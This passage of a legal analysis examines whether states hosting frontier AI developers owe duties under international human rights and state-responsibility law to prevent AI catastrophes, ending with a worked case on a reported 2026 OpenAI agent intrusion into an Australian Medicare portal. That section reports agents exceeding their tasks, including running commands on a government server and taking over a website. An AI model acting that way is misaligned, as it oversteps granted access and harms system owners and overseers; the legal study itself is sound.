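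The article also answers critics who say that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential threat is speculative. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His view helps to show that regulation can be sensible, but not that international law requires it. The right to life also gives some support to a permissive policy. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life, so a government could defend such a policy as a way of saving lives.

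### Whether the environmental cases reach AI

The claim that precaution is already part of the right to life rests almost entirely on environmental cases. Precaution's legal status outside environmental law is unsettled, so the claim depends heavily on how broadly those cases can be read.

The Human Rights Committee mentions precaution only in a paragraph on the environment, where it says states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used stronger language in its 2017 opinion, saying that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life, but only where there may be serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

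*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) arose from a gold mine that used cyanide near people's homes. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life. It used the precautionary principle to support its finding that Romania had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public. Chong (2022), in *The Positive Obligation to Prevent Climate Harm*, incorrectly describes the violation as a breach of the principle itself. The mine had already spilled cyanide into rivers, so nobody doubted that it was dangerous.

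*Billy v. Australia* (2022) counts against Druzin and colleagues' article more than for it. Islanders from the Torres Strait argued that rising seas threatened their lives. The article cites the Human Rights Committee's decision to show that a threat may lie ten to fifteen years ahead, but does not mention that the Committee found no violation of the right to life. In the Committee's view, that period gave Australia time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them. It did find that Australia had violated their rights to private and family life and to their culture. A host state could similarly argue that it still has time to prevent a loss of control over AI. One could reasonably reply that nobody can relocate humanity and that people may be unable to correct a loss of control once it happens, but this shows only that delay is dangerous if the threat is real.

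A claimant could make a better argument from the duty to regulate dangerous activities in *Öneryıldız* than from precaution. Although the danger in that case came from waste, the duty covers any activity that may put life at stake, and the Court has applied similar reasoning to hospitals. The claimant would only have to prove that developing frontier AI is dangerous in the relevant sense, not that precaution is a general principle of law.

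The 1991 report is an example of good evidence of danger. It named the gas, explained how it could explode, identified the missing safeguard and was sent to the officials who could act. Some AI evidence now comes close to this. When a developer reports that its own model has reached a critical level of cyber capability, or that without safeguards the model could help skilled attackers with biological weapons, a government has a specific warning from someone with the means to test it. General warnings about extinction are less like the 1991 report because they do not identify a particular model or a missing safeguard.

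The reasoning from environmental law therefore extends to only some AI dangers. A state that knew a model could help people make a virus, and allowed its release without safeguards, would struggle to distinguish its position from Turkey's. A claimant concerned about a hypothetical system that may one day escape control still needs the precautionary principle, which no human rights body has applied to anything similar.

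### Whether a threat to everyone is a threat to someone

A critic might object that a threat to all of humanity is too general to violate any one person's rights. Human rights law protects individuals, and courts are reluctant to hear complaints about policy from people who are no more affected than anyone else.

The objection fails arithmetically for extinction. If AI had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, each person would have a 0.1% chance of dying from it, however many others were also in danger. The individual risk is smaller if the disaster would kill only some people. A 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths in a population of eight billion gives the average person about a one in 80,000 chance of dying. (These probabilities are invented.) A possible catastrophe could therefore kill millions and still add only slightly to each person's risk, which makes it harder to present as a threat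 to a particular claimant.

The requirement that a risk be "real" and "immediate" causes more difficulty than the number of victims. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court explained that for climate change the test requires a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, with "material and temporal proximity" between the threat and the harm. An AI model already in use that could help attackers shut down hospitals might meet this test. Loss of control probably would not while specialists cannot say whether or roughly when it might happen.

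The nearest precedent for a small chance of a vast disaster is *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station objected to the extension of its licence. The European Court held that they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. The case shows that judges may turn away claimants who cannot distinguish their situation from that of the rest of the population. It does not settle how much care Switzerland owed the residents, because it concerned their right to a court hearing, not the right to life.

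The Human Rights Committee applies a similar test when a person resists deportation to a dangerous country. The risk must be personal and cannot come only from general conditions in that country, "except in the most extreme cases". A claimant could argue by analogy that a risk of human extinction falls within this exception, though the Committee was writing about violence and persecution in the receiving country, not about threats to the state's own population as a whole.

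### People abroad

The Covenant protects individuals within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee interprets this to include anyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is under the state's power or effective control. It also expects states to regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have "a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere.

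If a system trained in California escaped control and attacked power grids in Asia, the deaths would be a fairly direct result of activity in the United States. The impact of a model that explains how to make a virus is less direct, because someone else has to make and release the virus. The Committee has not said whether a third party's crime prevents an impact from being direct. But such crimes are foreseeable, and a government could reduce the risk by requiring safeguards before a model is released.

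The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in its 2017 opinion, which Colombia requested out of concern about large construction projects in the Caribbean. The Court held that people abroad come within a state's jurisdiction if the state has effective control over the activity that harms them and there is a causal link between that activity and the violation of their rights. Its 2025 opinion on the climate emergency builds on this approach and requires heightened due diligence from states.

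The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reached the same result in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained that five countries had done too little about their emissions. The Committee rejected the complaints because the children had not first gone to national courts. But it accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions, the emissions are causally linked to the harm, and the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

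The European Court refused to follow this approach in *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), in which six young people from Portugal sued their own country and 32 others over climate change. The Court accepted that each state controlled the sources of emissions on its own territory, but held that this did not give the other 32 states jurisdiction over people in Portugal. It reasoned that otherwise a state could owe Convention duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

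These decisions differ on what a state must control for the duty to apply. The Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child treat control over the source of the harm as enough. The European Court generally requires control over the victims or the territory where they are.

The source-based approach to jurisdiction suits AI better than it suits climate change. Few countries host frontier AI developers, so the approach would create duties for far fewer governments. That might address part of the European Court's concern about uncertainty, but not its concern about how many people could bring claims, since a global catastrophe could affect everyone.

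The 2017 opinion and the Human Rights Committee support Druzin and colleagues' claim that the duty crosses borders, but *Duarte Agostinho* shows that it does not do so under every human rights treaty. If a model built in London caused deaths in Kenya, the victims' families would probably have no claim against Britain under the European Convention, but they could still argue that Britain had violated the Covenant.

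### Who counts as a victim

A state can owe a duty that no individual can enforce. Under the European Convention, applicants must normally show that they are themselves victims of the violation, and *KlimaSeniorinnen* made this especially hard for individuals who complain about a danger that affects everyone. Four older Swiss women and an association with more than 2,000 members brought the case, arguing that heatwaves put older women at particular risk.

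The Court held that individuals can bring a climate claim only if the danger affects them with high intensity and they have a pressing need for individual protection because the state's measures are missing or inadequate. None of the four women met these conditions. The association could bring the claim, however, because it was lawfully established, worked to protect people from climate change and could genuinely represent those at risk. The Court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, and found it unnecessary to decide the claim under the right to life.

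An AI safety organisation probably would not have the same access. The Court allowed the association's claim because of features particular to climate change, including the interests of future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo* it declined to let associations bring claims over toxic waste. An AI organisation would have to argue that the threat of extinction is more like climate change than like local pollution. The argument about future generations is good, since extinction would prevent them from existing, but the Court could respond that there is a scientific consensus on climate change and a body of treaties addressing it.

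An individual would have a better chance after a smaller disaster. For example, a patient who depended on a ventilator and narrowly survived an AI-enabled attack on a hospital could show that the danger was intense and personal.

### The United States, China and other host states

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, so Article 6 binds it under international law. On ratification it declared that the Covenant's main provisions are not self-executing, so individuals cannot rely on them directly in American courts. It has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights, the main treaty on which the Inter-American Court bases its opinions.

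Since 1995 the American government has maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. It repeated this position in October 2017, in comments on the draft of *General comment No. 36*. The ICJ rejected this reading in its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, holding that the Covenant also applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. But occupying territory is very different from licensing a company whose products cause deaths elsewhere, and the opinion does not show that the Covenant covers such licensing.

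Even on the American reading, the United States must protect the lives of everyone within its borders. For the gravest risks, this duty would require many of the same measures as a duty to foreigners, because a pandemic or a loss of control over AI that killed millions of people abroad would threaten Americans too. Tests, safeguards and rules against the theft of models would protect both groups. The domestic duty would not, however, require the United States to warn foreign governments or deal with a danger that threatened only people abroad.

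The American government could also contest the domestic duty. Its 2017 comments objected to the Committee's account of how far states must protect people from private persons and companies. Denying the duty entirely would be hard to reconcile with Article 6, which requires states to protect life by law. The government could more plausibly accept the duty in general and argue that a disputed threat from AI does not yet require legislation.

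China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the Covenant does not bind China over what companies do in Beijing or Hangzhou. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join, but failing to regulate AI companies strictly would be unlikely to breach that obligation. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macao, as it did under British and Portuguese rule.

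China does, however, have relevant duties under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which it ratified in 1992. Article 6 recognises every child's right to life and requires states to ensure children's survival as far as possible. China made a reservation to the article, but it concerns family planning. Any AI catastrophe that caused mass death would kill children, and measures to protect them would in practice protect adults too. If the reasoning in *Sacchi* is correct, China may also owe this duty to children abroad. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, which reverses the usual comparison between the two countries.

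Britain and France have joined the Covenant, the European Convention and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so their treaty obligations on the right to life are more extensive than those of the United States or China. But their AI industries are smaller, and the most capable models are mostly built elsewhere.

Customary law could fill some gaps for states that have not joined a treaty. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is custom because states recognise it universally. That is convincing for the ban on arbitrary killing by a state's own agents, which few governments would deny. A customary duty to regulate private companies against an uncertain technological threat needs its own evidence of practice and opinio juris, and the American objections count against it. Custom probably requires China to do something about a known and serious danger to its own population.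 A customary right to life is a much weaker basis for protecting people outside China than the duty to prevent transboundary harm.

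## What follows from a breach and who could invoke it

A duty to prevent AI catastrophes is of little practical use unless other governments can complain while there is still time to prevent one. They can do so only if a state's conduct can breach international law before any harm occurs.

### When neglect becomes a breach

According to the main argument, a government that lets a company release a dangerous AI model without any tests has broken the law even if, by luck, nobody dies. The obstacle to this argument is Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility in the Convention on Biological Diversity compilation, under which the breach of a duty to prevent an event begins when the event does and lasts as long as the event continues. In *Trail Smelter*, for example, Canada's breach would have lasted as long as the smelter sent harmful fumes over the border.

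The ICJ applied this rule in the Bosnian genocide case of 2007. A state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but the Court held that the state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Investment law has a similar rule. States must give foreign investors "full protection and security", and the book chapter *The Characterization of the Obligation to Provide ‘Full Protection and Security’* explains that a breach requires both a lack of diligence and a harmful event.

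The contrary view is that the carelessness is itself the breach. Joan Donoghue, then the American judge on the ICJ, defended it in her *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015). She reasoned that due diligence applies to every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring, so a state that plans carelessly can be responsible even if its neighbours suffer no material damage. If damage follows, the state also owes reparation for it. Her opinion only partly supports a claim about AI. She was writing about projects that a state carries out itself, and although she thought much of her reasoning would also apply to activities a state authorises, she expressly left ultra-hazardous activities aside.

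Under the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, too, a state can be in breach without causing harm. The Court held that causation matters only for reparation, and it gave failure to regulate greenhouse gas emissions as one example of a wrongful act.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. Article 14(3) sets out when a duty to prevent an event is breached, but not which duties are of that kind. The duty in Article 3 of the Prevention Articles includes minimising risk, and a state can fail to do that even if no harm occurs. The view that a breach can occur without harm therefore seems the better reading of the general duty. But climate change was already causing harm in 2025, so the Court did not have to apply its statement to a risk that had not yet caused any. No ICJ judgment has yet found a breach of the general duty of care where the claimant had not proved damage.

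A host state could also argue that training a model is only preparation for a breach. In the 1997 case about dams on the Danube, Czechoslovakia had spent almost a year building the works to divert the river. The ICJ held that its breach began only when it dammed the Danube, because until then it could have abandoned the plan. A developer can likewise abandon a model before release. The comparison fails if training is itself dangerous, for example because the system could escape during tests. The argument also does not help a state that had a duty to assess the risk before work began.

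### Skipped assessments

A claim that a state failed to assess a risk avoids most of this difficulty, because the assessment is due before the project starts. But such a claim may achieve little, as *Pulp Mills* shows. One mill had been running for more than two years when the Court found Uruguay in breach in 2010. The Court refused Argentina's request to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, and it stayed open.

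The dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a border road is a closer precedent for AI because the duty to assess came from customary international law. The ICJ's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), a summary of the judgment, records that Costa Rica began building the road in December 2010. About 108 km of the planned 160 km followed the San Juan River. Two months later Costa Rica declared a state of emergency in the area because Nicaragua had sent soldiers into territory that both countries claimed. Costa Rica argued that the emergency exempted it from assessing the road's effects. The judges unanimously found that Costa Rica had breached this duty, but they rejected all the remaining claims in the two cases by thirteen votes to three.

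The Court did not accept that the emergency justified building before an assessment, and it held that studies Costa Rica made after construction had begun could not replace one. A host state that approved an untested model to stay ahead of a rival would probably have a weaker excuse than Costa Rica had, and testing the model after release would come too late.

The duty to notify is harder to enforce because, under the Court's test, it arises once an assessment has confirmed the risk. The Court found that Costa Rica had made no assessment, so it did not decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua.

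Donoghue objected that due diligence may require notice earlier. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the river or permit Costa Rica to take them, so Costa Rica could hardly assess the risk without asking Nicaragua. The same is true of AI, because a foreign government knows better than the host state which of its own hospitals and power stations run vulnerable software. Donoghue also doubted that customary international law contains a separate rule on assessment, but thought a state would be "hard pressed to explain" going ahead with a risky activity without an assessment.

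### What a claimant could obtain

A state that breaks international law must still perform the duty it broke. It must also stop any continuing breach, promise, if circumstances require, not to repeat it, and repair the damage. According to the International Court of Justice, stopping a breach may mean revoking the laws or administrative decisions that constitute it. A state that had licensed an untested model might therefore have to test it and suspend the licence in the meantime. In both river disputes, however, the only remedy for the procedural breach was a declaration that the state had acted unlawfully.

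After a disaster, the claimant could ask for restitution or compensation. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, which is impossible when people have died and nearly impossible when strangers have downloaded a model's weights. Compensation covers loss that can be valued in money. If the evidence is too poor for an exact figure, the Court can, in exceptional cases, award a single sum for the whole loss. In 2022 it awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for Uganda's conduct in a war, although the Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

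The Court can also issue binding interim orders, which come much faster than judgments. Costa Rica sued Nicaragua on 18 November 2010 and had an interim order by 8 March 2011, whereas the final judgment took five years. An AI model at the centre of a dispute would be obsolete by then, so an interim order might be the only useful remedy. But Nicaragua broke the 2011 order by digging two more channels in 2013.

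### Causation with many contributors

Suppose a company in state A trains a model on chips from state C. State A requires no tests. A criminal in state B then uses the model to shut down state D's power grid, and D wants A to pay for the damage.

In the climate proceedings, the International Court of Justice said that a claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The required link can vary with the rule the state broke and the kind of injury, and other causes do not excuse the wrongdoer. The Court rejected both some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation with so many contributors and other governments' request that it presume causation.

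For climate damage, the Court asked whether climate change produced a given event or trend, and then how far particular states were to blame for the resulting damage. Similarly, D would have to show that the model contributed to the attack, and then that A's failure to regulate the company also contributed. With the company's records, D might be able to show the model's role more precisely than scientists can show the role of climate change in a single storm. The second step is harder, because A could reply that tests would have missed the danger or that the criminal would have used another country's model.

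A similar problem defeated Bosnia's claim for compensation in the genocide case. Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, but nobody had shown with enough certainty that the massacre at Srebrenica would have been averted if Serbia had complied. In response, D could cite the Court's 2022 judgment against Uganda, in which the Court required Uganda to prove that a given injury in Ituri, a district it had occupied, did *not* result from its failure to keep order. But an occupying army has far more control over events than a regulator has over a company's customers, so D could not count on the same treatment.

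The criminal and the company are the most direct causes of the blackout, but D could not sue them at the ICJ, which hears cases only between states. D's claim against B would depend on whether B could reasonably have stopped the criminal. C is the most remote contributor, and if it only allowed the sale of ordinary hardware, D would struggle to show any breach. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, C would be responsible for assisting A's wrongful act only if it knew the circumstances of that act.

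D could claim against A without also claiming against B. If both were responsible for the same wrongful act, D could hold each responsible for it under Article 47, but could not recover more than its loss. More likely, they committed separate wrongs, one by failing to regulate a company and the other by failing to stop a criminal. The Court might then assign each a share of the damage. Under Article 39, D's own negligence also counts, so D might receive less if it had not fixed known faults in the grid's software.

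### Who may complain

D can complain because the attack specifically affected it. Before any harm occurs, it is less clear which states count as injured. A state that should have received notice of a dangerous model could argue that the host owed the notice to it individually. That state should object promptly, because under Article 45 a state can lose a claim by acquiescing.

Under Article 48, a state that has suffered no injury may still complain if the wrongdoer owed the duty to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes*, "towards all". The complaining state can demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that *erga omnes* duties include those to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse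 gas emissions, among them the duty to prevent transboundary harm.

The Court based this on the common interest of all states in "global environmental commons" such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Hospitals and power grids are not commons, so the holding does not automatically extend to AI. A risk of human extinction would be a strong candidate for the same treatment because every state has an interest in preventing it, but an attack on one country's banks would not be. The distinction matters less when a danger threatens nearly every country, since many states could then complain in their own right.

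### A case before the ICJ

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Costa Rica and Nicaragua had accepted its jurisdiction in advance through a regional treaty and general declarations. The United States had also made such a declaration, and Nicaragua relied on it in 1984 to sue over American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. After the Court decided to hear the case, the United States announced in October 1985 that it was withdrawing the declaration. China has no declaration in force because the government in Beijing refused in 1972 to recognise the one its predecessor had made.

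Either country could still consent to a particular case, or a claimant could rely on a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about its terms. Neither route is likely to help with AI. Some smaller hosts of AI developers are easier to sue, though their declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction often have exceptions. Britain's excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so Kenya could not rely on it.

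Suing a different country that accepts the Court's jurisdiction may not work either. In a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome, the Court refused to decide a claim that would have required it to rule on the responsibility of Albania, which had not consented. A claim that a chip-exporting country had assisted an American breach would probably fail for the same reason, because the Court would first have to decide whether the United States had committed one.

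A state that wins at the International Court of Justice can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

### An advisory opinion

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question without the host states' consent, but the process can take years. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), the students behind the campaign for a climate opinion began in 2019, so they waited about four years for the request and two more for the Court's unanimous answer. The Assembly adopted a resolution endorsing the opinion on 20 May 2026.

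Unlike the request, the resolution went to a vote, passing by 141 to 8 with 28 abstentions. United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024), a case study updated in August 2026, lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen.

The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), in its draft form before the vote, described the Court's opinion as an "authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". It called on states to comply with the duties the Court had identified and asked the Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance. The report was not to imply that any particular state was responsible for a breach. The Assembly will receive it in the session that opens in 2027 and return to the subject a year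 later.

The resolution does not bind states. Northeastern University School of Law argues that it still matters because the states that voted for it signalled that they accept the Court's conclusions as an accurate statement of the law. It is therefore good evidence of opinio juris on climate change. Voting against it does not exempt the United States from an already settled rule.

There seems to be no public proposal to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on extreme AI risk, though a campaign at an early stage, like the students' climate campaign in 2019, would be easy to miss. American opposition would not necessarily stop such a request. In 1994 the UN General Assembly requested the opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, over the objections of several nuclear powers.

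Supporters of an advisory opinion would have to choose the question carefully. A broad question might produce only general statements about due diligence. The judges could also hold that the customary duty does not cover software, and host states would cite that answer for decades. A question about AI-assisted pathogens would be safer because it is closest to the environmental rule, but the answer might offer little guidance on loss of control. Members of the Organization of American States could also ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has already accepted that a state can owe duties to people abroad, though its opinion would carry less weight with the United States and China.

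### Human rights bodies and domestic courts

Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only about states that have joined a separate protocol, which the United States, China and Britain have not. The Committee can also hear a complaint by one state against another if both have accepted the procedure. The United States accepted it in 1992, so another government could in principle bring a complaint about American AI policy, but no state has ever used the procedure. A complaint would lead to a report and perhaps conciliation, but not a binding order.

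Domestic courts can give binding orders to their own governments. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 2019 that the Netherlands had to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on human rights law and also referred to the no-harm rule. A similar claim about AI would be harder because governments have not agreed on anything like an emissions target.

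American courts are less promising, because the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even a binding ICJ judgment was not directly enforceable in domestic courts without legislation. Victims who sued the American government in their own country would normally face state immunity, which protects a state from foreign courts when it exercises governmental powers such as licensing. They might do better to sue the company under ordinary liability law.

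### Countermeasures

An injured state can also act without a court. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a duty owed to another state but is lawful because that state broke the law first. For example, a country harmed by an unregulated AI model might suspend a treaty that gives the host's airlines landing rights. Articles 49 to 54 in the Convention on Biological Diversity compilation set strict limits:

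- The only permitted aim is to make the other state comply, so punishment is excluded.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

The injured state judges for itself whether there was a breach, but if it is wrong, its countermeasure is unlawful. This is a serious risk when lawyers disagree on whether the duty covers AI at all. A small country may also harm itself more than the host by suspending trade or transport. The articles leave open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures, since Article 54 preserves only their right to take "lawful measures". Any state can take unfriendly steps that breach no duty, such as refusing to buy the host's AI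 products for its own ministries.

A threatened government might prefer to disable the dangerous model by hacking or bombing the data centre. Bombing would be a use of force, which the rules on countermeasures never permit. Hacking might be a lawful countermeasure if it caused no physical damage and the host state had already broken international law, but governments disagree about the limits.

If the host had committed no breach, the threatened state could plead necessity under Article 25. It would have to show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the host. In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity because it feared damage to its water supply and environment. The Court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary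 could not show that, and a state that feared a loss of control over AI would find it at least as hard.

### Whether an unenforceable duty is worthless

An obvious objection is that the countries that matter most can ignore these rules, because they can refuse to appear before the ICJ, veto enforcement and outlast most countermeasures. On this view, a duty with no court or penalty to enforce it is only an opinion about how states should behave.

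One reply is that a recognised duty changes negotiations. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), published nine days after the opinion, predicted that it would give smaller countries new leverage in climate talks. There is some evidence that the opinion has influenced governments. The Nordic countries had argued in the climate case that the duty to prevent transboundary harm did not cover the climate, yet Finland, Iceland and Sweden sponsored the 2026 draft that called on states to comply with it. They may have had diplomatic reasons, but they would now find it hard to return to their earlier argument.

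Chatham House also warned of the opposite effect, that governments worried about legal risk might avoid ambitious commitments. This could happen with AI. A country that published an alarming test result would show that it knew of the danger, so its lawyers might advise it to publish less.

Another reply is that claims can be brought in national courts, where a government cannot simply refuse to appear. Chatham House expected the climate opinion to strongly influence such claims. This helps most in countries whose courts readily apply international law, which US courts do not. But if courts that do so have jurisdiction over an American company, they could consider the duty when deciding how careful the company should have been.

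The duty also affects which state must justify its conduct. The International Court of Justice held that a state outside the climate treaties can satisfy customary law by cooperating in an equivalent way, but must show that its policies and practices meet its customary duties. An AI treaty could put the same burden on a host state that did not join.

Even without a treaty, a threatened government can follow Article 11 of the Prevention Articles by writing to the host state, naming a particular model, giving documented reasons for concern and asking for the risk assessment. The detailed procedure may not be binding customary law, and no court could force the United States or China to reply. But if the model later caused a disaster, the host state could not deny having been warned.

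## Two cases worked through: the 2026 Medicare intrusion and an AI-assisted pandemic

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website. The intrusion did little damage and hurt nobody. In a second, hypothetical case, an AI model helps a terrorist group start a pandemic that kills millions. In both cases, the claim would be against the state that hosts the developer, so the same questions apply.

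### The intrusion and the response

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a portal where researchers look up figures on Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June US time (early 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password.

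The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to regain access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

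OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

In New York on 23 September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the intrusion and promised "legal consequences" (Hall, *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). OpenAI apologised within a week and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI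 outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers considered international law. Albanese said AI companies would have to report such incidents, though the recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting. He also promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator that could impose penalties.

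These measures concern companies and Australian law. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and published accounts of the complaint don't mention any claim that the United States broke international law. It is unclear whether the agent broke even Australian law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it broke no current law, but also that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, urged governments to enforce their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

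### Attribution and harm

The intrusion was almost certainly not an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, an essay by a former Biden White House official, finds no suggestion that either the US government or OpenAI ordered it. The United States would be responsible if it later adopted the company's conduct as its own, but expressing regret or helping with the investigation would not count as adopting it. Australia would therefore have to base its claim on what American officials failed to do.

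The harm is too small for most of the rules. The agent read aggregate figures and left a test file, which is hardly significant harm under the Prevention Articles. Australia had to pay for an investigation and repairs, but those costs would be a weak basis for a claim when nothing stopped working. The intrusion also fails the physical test, unless changing a few bits on a disk counts as a physical consequence, a reading that would cover every email. Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual*, the most favourable statement of due diligence for cyber operations, would not help Australia either, because it requires serious adverse consequences.

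A better argument is that the agent posed a risk of significant harm, because it might have reached a system on which patients' lives depended. But one intrusion into an old statistics portal is weak evidence of such a risk. Australia would need to show what else the agent could have done and how likely it was to try.

### What Washington could have known

The *Corfu Channel* rule requires actual knowledge, and the United States could hardly have known of this intrusion in June if, as OpenAI says, the company learned of it only in August.

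The year's other agent incidents don't fill the gap, because they became public too late. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents (Tsvetelina van Benthem, *Two nodes of interaction*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026), but the press didn't report it until September. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, happened in mid-July, and OpenAI took about a week to detect it, according to investigators' timelines (The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*). The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests in 10 of 122 runs.

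The United States has a weaker legal position under the environmental rule, which obliges states to look for information about danger. If American regulators had required developers to monitor their agents and report such episodes, they might have learned of the German incident before June. Australia could argue that the United States didn't know because it had chosen not to ask. That argument is reasonable, but the rule covers only risks of environmental harm, and a statistics portal is not part of the environment.

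The United States would find it much harder to plead ignorance after a second intrusion. On 16 October, three American agencies published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits of its task without being told to (Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*). This definition closely fits what happened in June. The United States has therefore had an official description of the danger since October, although that is not the same as knowing about a particular attack.

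### Care and notice

Before June, a reasonable US rule might have required developers to keep test agents away from live systems, or to run automatic checks for agents that look for a way around a refusal. A rule that covered only models released to the public would have missed this agent, because it was internal. Software can search billions of test runs for such behavior, which nobody could do by hand. These measures are inferences from the general standard of care, and no court has said that a state must impose them.

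A gap in Australia's own law weakens its complaint. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that reporting such breaches was at their discretion and said they would welcome a duty to report them (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Article 10 of the Prevention Articles takes the threatened state's own standards into account, so Australia could not easily blame the United States for lacking a rule in June that Australia also lacked. Australia's position should improve once its legislation is in force.

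After the intrusion became public, the main American measure in these accounts was the October guidance. It rightly focuses mainly on training and testing but, like the White House accord, is voluntary. A claimant could still use it to show that the precautions it describes are practicable.

A company's email is not notice from a state. Whether the United States owed Australia a separate notice depends on what its officials knew between 12 August and 10 September. If OpenAI told them nothing, they had nothing to pass on, and Australia's complaint would be that American law let the company keep quiet. If OpenAI told them and they waited, Australia would have a stronger claim under *Corfu Channel*, because the server was still vulnerable.

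Instead of sending every warning itself, a host government could require companies to write directly to the foreign government, through an official channel and within a fixed time. That would have avoided most of the delay in this case, though Australia would still have needed someone to read the warning. If Australia claimed compensation for losses during those days, its own slowness would count against it.

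### Sovereignty and intent

A claim that the intrusion violated Australia's sovereignty would not depend on the law of prevention. Most states that have taken a position consider sovereignty a binding rule of its own in cyberspace, but Britain treats it as a principle from which other rules derive, according to Lawfare's *The International Law Sovereignty Debate and Development of International Norms*. Van Benthem assumes that the rule exists.

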